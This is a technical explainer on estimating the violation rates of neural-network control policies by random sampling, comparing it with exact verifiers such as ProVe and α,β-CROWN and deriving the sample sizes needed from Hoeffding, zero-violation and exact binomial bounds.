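# Estimating neural-network safety violations by sampling instead of exact verification during training

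## Safety properties and violation rates

Sampled safety estimation estimates how widely a neural network breaks a safety rule. An engineer writes the rule as a region of possible inputs and a requirement on the network's output there. For example, a rule might forbid driving forward when an obstacle is close in front. A program draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on each one and counts the failures. The share of failures approximates the network's violation rate, which is the fraction of the region, by volume, where the network breaks the rule. Exact methods compute this rate with a proof, but they are usually too slow to run repeatedly during training.

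### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to an action. The running example comes from *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023), in which trained policies steer a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, to a goal without a map. The network takes thirteen numbers as input. Eleven are distance readings from a laser scanner, each between 0 and 1, with small values for near obstacles. The other two are the distance and heading of the goal, each between −1 and 1. Every layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one score for each available action, which is a combination of forward speed and turning speed. Only the action with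 the highest score matters for checking safety.

Reinforcement learning sets the network's weights through a repeated loop. A simulator passes the current observation to the network, the simulated robot carries out the action the network chooses, and the simulator returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In the robot example, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal. On every other step it is the distance gained towards the goal minus a small constant, which favours short paths. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with high total reward more likely, and the loop repeats with the updated network. The total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less. Marchesini and colleagues ran most of their experiments with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps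 each change to the policy small.

This reward does not account for obstacles. A collision produces a separate cost signal, and the trainer has to decide what to do with it. In some simulated rooms the robot can pass through obstacles, so a policy may collect more reward by taking the unsafe route.

### Writing down a safety property

A safety property consists of a precondition, which is a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which is a requirement on the network's output for every input in that region. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), the standard survey of the field, expresses this as an implication: if the input belongs to one set, the output must belong to another.

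The robot's rule about obstacles in front looks like this in full:

- The front reading, sixth of the eleven, lies in [0, 0.05].
- The other ten distance readings lie anywhere in [0, 1].
- Both goal coordinates lie anywhere in [−1, 1].
- For every such input, the chosen action must not be action 4, which is "move forward".

Marchesini and colleagues measured 0.05 as the minimum normalised distance the robot needs to avoid an obstacle ahead when turning at maximum speed. The rule leaves the goal coordinates free, so it also covers the case where the goal lies directly behind the obstacle and the reward favours driving at the obstacle.

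Checking one input against the rule is easy. The program runs the network once, subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score, and takes the largest difference. If that difference is not above zero, the forbidden action has the highest score and the input is a violation. In a three-action example from the same paper, the scores are 3, 1 and 2 and the first action is forbidden. The differences are 0, −2 and −1, so the input is a violation. Checking the whole region is hard only because it is a thirteen-dimensional box, which contains more inputs than any list of test cases could cover.

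Properties of this kind cover a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls checking them step-wise verification and distinguishes it from multi-step verification, which follows the robot and its surroundings through time. A policy can respect a rule at every step and still end up in an unsafe situation after many steps. The practical advantage of step-wise properties is that checking them requires only the network, not a model of the environment.

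### What a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that either proves a property holds on the whole region or finds an input that breaks it, called a counterexample. An annual competition gives a good picture of current verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and none for running out of time or returning "unknown". It lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

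That heavy penalty reflects the importance of soundness. A sound verifier never calls an unsafe region safe, while a complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. A simple method can easily be sound without being complete. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy network whose two inputs each range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic carries those ranges through the network layer by layer and yields a guaranteed output range of −5 to 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but not whether it always stays below 5. Because the computed range is an overestimate, the true outputs might still all lie below 5, so the method has to return "unknown" for that rule. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes tightens the ranges, and complete verifiers commonly rely on some form of splitting.

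Papers use different conventions for postconditions and verifier answers, which can mislead a reader moving between them. Many write the postcondition as the *negation* of the desired behaviour, so that the verifier searches for an input that satisfies it. "SAT" (satisfiable) then means that a violation exists, and "UNSAT" means that the network is safe. At least one of the founding papers on violation rates uses the two terms the other way round. In what follows, the postcondition is always the behaviour the engineer wants.

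Even a proof has a small caveat, because many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, whereas actual networks run with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that whether an input extremely close to the boundary is a counterexample can depend on how the network is executed. This is a minor problem for yes/no answers, which a single input can decide, but it should matter much less for a violation rate, since inputs that close to the boundary normally take up almost no volume.

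### From whether to how much

Suppose a network A drives the robot forward into an obstacle only when the front reading is above 0.049 and the goal-distance coordinate is above 0.9. A second network, B, does so whenever the goal-heading coordinate is between −0.8 and 0.8, regardless of the other readings. A verifier finds a counterexample for each network and returns "violated" for both.

The two networks differ in how much of the property's region they fail on. The region has volume 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 0.2, since the ten free distance readings each contribute a factor of 1. Network A fails on a volume of 0.001 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.0002, or 0.1% of the region. Network B fails on 0.05 × 2 × 1.6 = 0.16, or 80% of it. If further training reduced network B's failure rate from 80% to 5%, the verifier would still return the same verdict.

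The violation rate is this ratio. Write R for the region and call an input in R unsafe if the network's output there breaks the requirement. Then

p = (volume of the unsafe part of R) / (volume of R),

so that p = 0 for a network that respects the property everywhere, leaving aside stray violations with no volume, and p = 1 for one that breaks it almost everywhere. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define it by counting points instead, on the ground that a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. Their worked example is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never be negative. At a resolution of two decimal places the region has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 give a negative output. The violation rate is therefore 87.7%. A yes/no verifier would have reported a single bad point, such as the input (1, 0),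 for which the output is −5.

The violation rate is especially useful when a property covers a wide region of inputs. Much verification work concerns tiny neighbourhoods, such as all images that differ only slightly from one photograph, and a well-trained network has a fair chance of satisfying the property for every input in such a neighbourhood. The robot's rule covers a twentieth of everything the robot could observe. Trained networks rarely follow a rule that broad without exception, so the verdict is almost always "violated".

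The idea of measuring the unsafe share predates the term "violation rate". In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the probability that a property fails when inputs follow a chosen distribution. They argued that full verification is neither necessary nor realistic for most applications, which usually have some acceptable level of risk. The violation rate is the special case in which inputs are uniformly distributed over the region. It therefore measures the unsafe share of the region's volume, which may differ from how often the robot would misbehave in use.

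The term "violation rate" comes from robotics. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) introduced it along with the safe rate, the percentage of the region where the property holds. The method was "semi-formal" because it divided the region into boxes, as a verifier would, but estimated the range of outputs in each box from a handful of sampled inputs instead of proving it. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) replaced the samples with guaranteed ranges in a tool called ProVe (Property Verifier). The measure is still in use. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports mean violation rates of about 1% and 13% for navigation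 policies with memory on 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids, respectively.

### Why the number is wanted during training

Violation rates can help in choosing among trained networks. In the 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues selected six aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had all reached the maximum total reward, so reward alone gave no reason to prefer one over another. The networks' violation rates on two rules of the form "if there is an intruder close on the left, never turn left" ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

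A trainer who checks safety only at the end of training may miss the safest network. The 2020 experiments tracked the safe rate of navigation policies throughout training. It was high at first because the untrained robot hardly moved, then rose and fell roughly in step with the success rate. At around epoch 25,000, after many successful epochs, the policies began to pass closer to obstacles to shorten their paths, and the safe rate dropped although the robot still seemed to be solving its task.

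The location of the unsafe inputs also changes during training. In a 2024 study, Corsi and colleagues trained policies on a grid game with randomly placed obstacles and mapped the violation rate cell by cell at several points near the end of training. The snapshots performed similarly in ordinary tests, but between updates 440 and 500 the violation rate for one cell near the bottom of the grid fell from 0.069 to 0.029, while the rate for another near the top rose from 0.003 to 0.033. The game is small and artificial, and the changes are small in absolute terms. Still, they are a good reason to distrust a plan that measures violations once, repairs the bad region and continues training, since the repair may move the violations elsewhere.

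Marzari and colleagues list guiding training among the main uses of a violation count. Marchesini and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty based on the current violation rate from the ordinary reward. The usual alternative is an indicator cost, which is positive when the robot reaches an unsafe state and zero otherwise. The training algorithm can learn little from an indicator cost until the robot has reached unsafe states, often many of them. A violation rate can be computed without any collisions, because it requires only the network and the written property.

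In this scheme, the program needs a new violation rate whenever the robot's observation falls inside a property's region, which happens often when the robot is among obstacles. A rate computed before the last weight update is out of date because the network has since changed. Computing the rate exactly can take minutes, even for networks as small as these.

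## What exact verification costs

### Why the problem is hard in theory

Most verified networks are ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit is on and passes its input through if the input is positive, and is otherwise off and outputs zero. For each pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and checking a safety property on a linear function is easy. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 hidden units. Most can never occur, but no known method of skipping the irrelevant ones is fast for every network.

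Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a safety violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if a suitable piece of evidence lets anyone confirm a "yes" quickly. Finding a violation qualifies because running the network once on a bad input confirms the violation. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In 2023, Marzari and colleagues extended the argument to counting violations.

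The argument starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not c" becomes 1 − c, and the clause becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The max(0, …) is a ReLU unit. If a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the sum in the inner brackets is 0 and y = 0, so the clause is false. Every other choice makes the sum at least 1 and y = 1. The network's output is the sum of the y values of all n clauses, so it equals n exactly when the whole formula is true. The safety property is that the output never equals n. A verifier that could settle this quickly for every such network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

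The translation also preserves the number of solutions. Each assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting violations is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. That counting problem is complete for #P (read "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues concluded that counting a network's violations is also #P-complete. Their proof allows each input variable only the values 0 and 1, though they note that a finer grid would also work. Counting is more demanding than deciding whether any violation exists, because a single violating input is enough to settle that question.

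Both results concern the worst case. They imply that no method is fast on every network as networks grow, unless every problem in NP has a fast method. They don't determine the running time for any particular network, and ordinary training isn't designed to produce networks with one bad input among 10³⁰ candidates. Even networks built that way can be manageable at moderate sizes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the proof. Three tools solved all 100. SobolBox, which searches by sampling inputs, solved only 10 and incurred 33 penalties, probably because the violating inputs in these networks are isolated corners that a random sample almost never hits.

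### Counting by splitting the region

The exact algorithm in the 2023 paper turns any complete yes/no verifier into a counter. The worked example is the tiny two-input network whose output should never be negative, on a grid of 10,201 points. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the verifier whether any input in the region gives a negative output. A "no" would mean a violation rate of 0. Here the verifier finds one.
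2. It asks the opposite question, whether any input gives an output of zero or more. A "no" would mean that the whole region is unsafe and the rate is 1. Here the answer is again yes, since 1,250 of the grid points are safe.
3. Because the region contains both kinds of input, the program cuts it into two equal halves and asks both questions about each half.
4. It repeats this until every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces.

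Here the unsafe pieces contain 8,951 points, which is where the violation rate of 87.7% comes from.

The program can classify a large box far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs with at most two queries, without checking its points one by one. Boxes that the boundary crosses take longer, because the program has to keep halving them until each piece is entirely safe, entirely unsafe, or as small as a grid cell. In two dimensions, a slanted boundary crosses roughly one or two hundred cells of width 0.01. In five dimensions, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface and can cross on the order of 100⁴ cells, or 100 million. At a thousandth of a second per query, checking those cells alone would take more than a day.

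Exact verification took much longer on networks with more inputs. Marzari and colleagues tested small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, using a 2018 branch-and-bound verifier called BaB on a desktop PC. For three networks with two inputs, the exact count took 234, 196 and 210 minutes. Their violation rates were 21%, 55% and 68%, so the size of the unsafe region made little difference to the time. No count for a network with five or ten inputs finished within 24 hours.

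The exact counter also failed on ACAS Xu, the field's standard benchmark, which consists of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. The property tested, usually called property 2, requires that the "clear of conflict" output never has the highest score when an intruder is distant and much slower than the network's own aircraft. Thirty-four of the 45 networks violate it, and the counter ran out of time on all 34.

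A faster verifier would shorten these times, since the algorithm works with any complete verifier, but the number of pieces would still grow steeply with the number of inputs. The paper also proposes a faster method, CountingProVe, which is randomised and returns an interval containing the true rate with 99% confidence. It took 34 to 45 minutes on the two-input networks and about four hours on each ACAS Xu network. That is much better than a failed 24-hour run, but still far too slow to repeat during training.

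### ProVe and the training budget

ProVe, the 2021 tool that computes violation rates from guaranteed output ranges, avoids calling a separate verifier for each box. It stores each box as a row containing the lower and upper limits of every input, and a single matrix multiplication halves all the boxes at once. A graphics processor (GPU) then computes output ranges for many boxes in parallel. If the forbidden action's highest possible score in a box is below some other action's lowest possible score, the box is safe. If the forbidden action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the whole box is unsafe. If neither condition holds, ProVe halves the box again.

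Splitting could continue forever, so the user sets a resolution at which it stops. In their navigation tests, Corsi and colleagues set this resolution to the precision of the laser scanner. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but they hoped the parallel design would let the analysis run inside the training loop.

Marchesini and colleagues, who included two of ProVe's three developers, timed ProVe two years later and decided against this. They computed violation rates for ten navigation policies saved at random points in training, using three rules about obstacles in front, on the left and on the right. ProVe took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average. Sampling took 0.053 seconds with 100 inputs and 0.060 seconds with 10,000, and its average result was within one percentage point of ProVe's. The sample that was a hundred times larger took only 13% longer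 because the network processes the whole batch in parallel.

If a training run needs 1,000 violation rates, ProVe would take nearly 44 hours to compute them, while sampling 10,000 inputs for each rate would take one minute in total. Researchers also need to repeat training with different random seeds to get reliable results. Marchesini and colleagues used ten seeds per method, which would bring the total time to about 18 days for ProVe and ten minutes for sampling.

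The paper gives a single average time for each method under the results for all three rules, and doesn't specify whether a timed run evaluates one rule or all three. If it evaluates one, a robot in a tight corner where all three rules apply would need three runs per step, and 1,000 such steps would take about 131 hours with ProVe and three minutes with sampling. In either case, ProVe takes about 2,600 times as long as sampling.

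Running time depends on more than the number of inputs, so ProVe's success with thirteen inputs doesn't contradict the exact counter's failure with five. The two experiments used different networks and different software, and ProVe stops at a resolution the user chooses. A boundary that depends mainly on a few of the thirteen inputs would also need far fewer pieces than the worst case.

The older ProVe timings on ACAS Xu need more caution because they may well measure the time to reach a verdict, not to complete a count. In the 2021 paper, ProVe took between 5 and 345 seconds per property on average. It took 340 seconds on property 2, where the verifier Neurify took more than five hours, but the exact counter later failed on that property after 24 hours. Neurify returns only yes or no, and Corsi and colleagues list no violation rates for these properties.

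### How fast current verifiers are

Yes/no verification has become much faster. When researchers first attempted the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and some runs never finished. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025, where each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Linear bound propagation encloses each hidden unit's output between two linear functions of its input. This keeps track of how the units depend on each other, so it gives tighter output ranges than plain interval arithmetic, which carries only a lowest and highest value through the network. The program adjusts the slopes of the linear functions to tighten the ranges further. If the ranges are still inconclusive, the program uses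 branch and bound to split either the input box or the state of a hidden unit, on or off, and tries again on each part. A GPU handles many parts at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now seem to be converging on this design.

How well exact verification works depends heavily on the network and the property. One 2025 benchmark used control networks with two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters, and required properties to hold over the entire state space, which is closer to the robot's wide rule than most benchmarks are. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 64.5% of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, although those properties covered only tiny changes to a single image.

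Another tool, NNV, solved 95% of the image problems according to the official table, but that figure is doubtful. NNV reported 190 of the 200 problems as safe, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools' results conflict on at least 19. This may be because NNV's developers had added a method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

None of these results is a violation rate, since a tool earns full points as soon as it finds one counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe the same scoring in the 2026 edition. Competition times are therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to compute a violation rate, particularly for unsafe networks. On property 2 of ACAS Xu, Marzari and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds for each of three networks that violated the property, but 74 and 85 seconds for two that did not. Proving safety takes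 longer because the verifier has to cover the whole input region.

During training, a yes/no verifier almost always returns "violated". It usually does so quickly, but random sampling would often find a violation just as easily. If a policy fails on 81% of the region, as the navigation policies did on average for the obstacle-in-front rule, the first random input is a counterexample about four times out of five. A yes/no verifier gives an exact violation rate only when that rate is 0% or 100%, and this is most useful when it proves the rate is zero.

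Some tools map the unsafe region. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several of them on VCAS, a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. An exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). PREMAP, which proves only part of the region unsafe, took 12.8 seconds and covered 90.8% of it. Two sampling methods with probabilistic guarantees reached similar coverage in 0.65 and 0.3 seconds.

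PREMAP took longer on harder control tasks: 32 seconds for balancing a pole on a cart, 85 seconds for a simulated lunar lander and 656 seconds for an aircraft rejoining a formation. It also covered less of the unsafe region, between 75% and 79%. The survey gives no times for exact methods on these three tasks, but it reports that such methods often run out of memory because they break the region into too many fragments.

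A compromise is to prove a lower and an upper bound on the rate and stop before the two meet. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to decide where to split the input space. Its program samples inputs from a box and fits a regression tree, which cuts the box into smaller ones along the apparent boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A bound-propagation verifier then tries to prove each small box wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The program adds up the probability of the proven boxes and moves on to the most probable unproven one. The samples affect only the speed, because only proven boxes count towards the bounds. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so the bounds are on the probability of a violation rather than the share of volume that is unsafe, but the same method would work for volumes.

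On nine ACAS Xu networks, this took between 47 and 386 seconds with a high-end GPU. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, ran for more than two hours on all nine. The gap between the bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, which is wide for networks that rarely fail. For one network, the proved range for the probability of violation was 0.01% to 7.6%. That could rule out a very bad policy, but could not show whether the latest weight update had made a fairly good one safer. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden units, runs took 13 to 34 seconds but left gaps of 8 to 65 percentage points.

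The following table uses these times to calculate how long 1,000 evaluations would take. The experiments used different hardware and networks, so only large differences are informative.

| Result | Network | One run | 1,000 runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 2 inputs, 64 hidden units | 196–234 min | 136–163 days | Marzari and colleagues, 2023 |
| Exact map of the unsafe region | VCAS | 6,352 s | 74 days | Marzari and colleagues, 2026 |
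| Violation rate from ProVe | Navigation, 13 inputs | 157 s | 44 hours | Marchesini and colleagues |
| Proved lower and upper bounds | ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 47–386 s | 13–107 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Proof covering 90.8% of the unsafe region | VCAS | 12.8 s | 3.6 hours | Marzari and colleagues, 2026 |
| Estimate from 10,000 samples | Navigation, 13 inputs | 0.060 s | 1 minute | Marchesini and colleagues |

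### When exact computation is affordable

Whether exact computation is practical depends mostly on how often the trainer needs an answer. For networks the size of ACAS Xu, a final yes/no check now takes under two minutes per property on a rented cloud machine. Computing the exact violation rate at a few points in training is also realistic if ProVe runs as fast as it did on the navigation policies. At that speed, 20 saved policies would take about 52 minutes. For a wide property on a network with many more inputs, computing even one exact rate may be infeasible.

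A penalty that needs a new rate at every risky step requires much more computation. A program 100 times faster than ProVe would still take 26 minutes to compute 1,000 rates and more than four hours to compute 10,000, while sampling would take ten minutes to estimate 10,000. Marchesini and colleagues therefore used sampled estimates during training and ProVe for the finished policies.

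## How sample size determines accuracy

### The sampling procedure

The sampled estimates that Marchesini and colleagues used during training require only ordinary runs of the network. The program computes each one in five steps:

1. It adds a layer to the network. For each action, the new layer outputs that action's score minus the forbidden action's score.
2. It draws m inputs uniformly at random from the region. This is easy for a box, because the program can draw each coordinate separately between its limits.
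3. It runs all m inputs through the extended network as one batch.
4. It counts the inputs for which the largest difference is zero or less. On these inputs the forbidden action wins.
5. It divides the count by m.

One of the differences is always zero because it subtracts the forbidden action's score from itself. The test in step 4 therefore checks whether any other action scores higher, and a tie counts as a violation.

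In the paper's three-action example, with scores of 3, 1 and 2, the program draws only one input. That input is a violation, so the estimated violation rate is 1/1, or 100%. A single input can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%, whatever the true rate.

Marchesini and colleagues also state the requirement as an inequality, in which the forbidden action's score must be below every other score. This is stricter than the criterion in their algorithm. If the scores were 2, 1 and 3 and the first action were forbidden, the robot would take the third action, so the algorithm would count no violation, but the inequality would fail because 2 is not below 1. The algorithm's criterion is the right one for a violation rate because it matches what the robot would do.

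If several rules apply at once, the program draws m inputs from each rule's region. It then estimates the average violation rate by dividing the total number of violations by m times the number of rules. With three rules, an average of 33% could mean that the policy breaks each rule a third of the time, or that it always breaks one and never the others.

### The error for a given sample size

Let X be 1 if a sampled input is a violation and 0 if it is not. Because the inputs are uniform, X equals 1 with probability p, the violation rate. The mean of X is p, and since X² = X, its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The sampled estimate, written p̂, is the average of m independent copies of X. Its mean is also p, so it is not systematically too high or too low, and its variance is

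p(1 − p)/m.

The standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of its typical error, is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the fraction of the region on which the policy fails and m is the number of samples. For a policy that fails on 81% of the region, it is 3.9 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.39 points with 10,000. It is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(2√m).

A trainer doesn't know p in advance, so a guarantee has to hold for every possible value. Hoeffding's inequality provides one, and its derivation is short. For any positive number λ, the estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when exp(λm(p̂ − p)) is at least exp(λmε). Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to the mean of the first quantity divided by the second. Because the samples are independent, that mean is a product of m identical factors, each of them the mean of exp(λ(X − p)). Hoeffding proved that each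 factor is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever p is. The probability is therefore at most

exp(m(λ²/8 − λε)),

which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the sample size:

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

| Sample size m | Maximum error at 95% confidence | Maximum error at 99% confidence |
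|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 16.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 100,000 | 0.43 points | 0.51 points |

A 95% confidence level means that if a program repeated the whole estimate many times on the same network, at least 95% of the results would lie within the stated error of the true value.

Random errors partly cancel when samples are averaged, so the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples. Making the estimate ten times more accurate therefore requires a hundred times as many samples. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra samples, because the sample size grows only logarithmically as δ, the permitted failure probability, shrinks. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence cuts δ by a factor of 50 but only about doubles the sample size.

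The number of network inputs doesn't appear in the formula. Each sample gives one yes/no result, so estimating the violation rate is like estimating the bias of a coin, and the unsafe region affects the result only through its total volume. By contrast, a grid with ten points along each of the robot's thirteen inputs would have 10¹³ points. More inputs can make each run of the network slower, and drawing uniform samples can be difficult if the region isn't a box, but neither changes the number of samples needed. However, the estimate gives almost no information about where the violations are.

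These are absolute errors. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a policy that fails on 81% of the region, but it is too large to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, which requires different sampling methods.

### When no sample is a violation

A tighter bound is available when none of the samples is a violation. Suppose the true rate is above ε. Each sample then misses the unsafe part of the region with probability below 1 − ε, so all m samples miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^m. If

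(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ,

a network with a violation rate above ε has at most a δ chance of producing a clean sample. For ε = 1% and 99% confidence, the smallest sufficient m is 459. Hoeffding's inequality applied to 459 clean samples would show only that the rate is below about 7.1%.

Showing that the violation rate p is below ε with confidence 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε samples, provided none of them is a violation. A bound ten times lower therefore needs only ten times the samples. For example, showing that p is below 0.1% with 99% confidence takes 4,603 violation-free samples. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it must also hold for p = 1/2, so it doesn't use the fact that the variance p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is.

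The chance that a network with 459 clean samples is acceptable depends partly on how common bad networks are, so the bound doesn't make it 99%. If a trainer tests 1,000 networks that all fail on slightly more than 1% of the region, about ten will pass.

Showing with 99% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% takes 459 samples if no violations are allowed and 662 if one is allowed. The trainer must choose the sample size in advance. If the trainer draws 459 samples, finds one violation, and then draws another 203 and accepts the network if those are clean, a network with a violation rate of exactly 1% has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from about 1% to 1.6%.

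The zero-violation bound is the same formula as Samuel Wilks's 1942 result on tolerance limits, which *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses to classify boxes as safe or unsafe. Wilks's result concerns numerical values, so each input needs a safety margin that is positive when the network is safe there. For the robot, this could be the best permitted action's score minus the forbidden action's score. Given the smallest margin among m sampled inputs, the result sets a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the share of the whole region with a margin at least that large.

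The points in the region can be ranked from the largest margin to the smallest. The share of the region with margins at least as large as the smallest sampled margin is below s only if all m samples fall within the top fraction s of the ranking, which happens with probability s^m. That share is therefore at least s with probability 1 − s^m. Marzari and colleagues derive the same expression using an integral. If the smallest sampled margin is positive, at least a fraction s of the region is safe with that confidence. Setting s = 1 − ε and requiring a confidence of at least 1 − δ again gives (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ.

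Wilks's version gives slightly more information because it bounds the size of the margin as well as its sign. If the smallest margin among 459 samples is 0.3, then with 99% confidence the forbidden action trails by at least 0.3 on at least 99% of the region.

### Tighter intervals

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use, but it often requires more samples than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson. Statistical model checking tests a system on random simulated runs until a bound on its failure probability holds with a chosen confidence, so the same yes/no statistics apply. For an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 samples and the exact interval at most 9,701.

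The exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which observing this many violations or fewer would have probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which observing this many or more would have probability δ/2. If the sample contains no violations, the upper limit is the zero-violation bound with δ/2 in place of δ.

The exact interval's advantage over the one from Hoeffding's inequality is greatest when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 samples are violations, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, while Hoeffding's runs from 0 to 5.3%. At an observed rate of 50%, the margins of error are closer, at 3.1 percentage points for the exact interval and 4.3 for Hoeffding's.

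Some other popular intervals are too narrow. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution replaces p in the variance formula with the observed rate, so its width is zero when the samples contain no violations, even if there are only 20 of them. Budde and colleagues classify it as unsound because it misses the true value more often than its stated confidence allows. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction is a better approximation. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), it needed fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality and was preferable to the exact interval for rates near one half, but the exact interval was narrower near 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues still prefer the exact interval because Wilson's coverage can fall slightly short at high confidence levels when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

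Empirical Bernstein bounds are another option. They replace the worst-case variance with the variance observed in the sample, written v. The error bound in Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, is

√(2v·ln(2/δ)/m) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

The first term shrinks when nearly all samples have the same result. The second term accounts for error in the observed variance and is large when m is small.

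Yu and colleagues trained a network to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They sampled starting states uniformly and counted a run as a success if the network's commands stayed within a set distance of the optimal ones all the way to a target zone. They wanted to show a success probability of at least 90% with 99.999% confidence. About 91% of the sampled runs succeeded at every sample size.

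The table gives the published lower bounds on the success probability. The last column adds an exact binomial bound calculated from the same results. For the two smaller samples, the observed share must be calculated from the published Hoeffding bounds.

| Samples | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.836 | 0.842 | about 0.870 |
| 10,000 | 0.885 | 0.893 | about 0.897 |
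| 100,000 | 0.902 | 0.905 | about 0.906 |

With 1,000 samples, the empirical Bernstein bound is barely better than Hoeffding's because the second term makes up about 40% of its error, while the exact bound is clearly better. At 100,000 samples, all three methods reach the 90% target and differ little. The exact interval is the sensible default for yes/no results because it is never much harder to compute and has no correction term that dominates in small samples. Empirical Bernstein bounds are more useful for averages of quantities that can take many values, where the binomial distribution doesn't apply.

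The definition of a failure mattered much more than the choice of interval. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues ran the controller from 500,000 random starting states, and every run converged without breaking a constraint. By the zero-violation bound, the probability that a run fails to converge or breaks a constraint is below about 0.0023% at the same confidence level. The upper bound from the earlier test was 9.5% because that test counted any large deviation from the optimal commands as a failure, even a harmless one.

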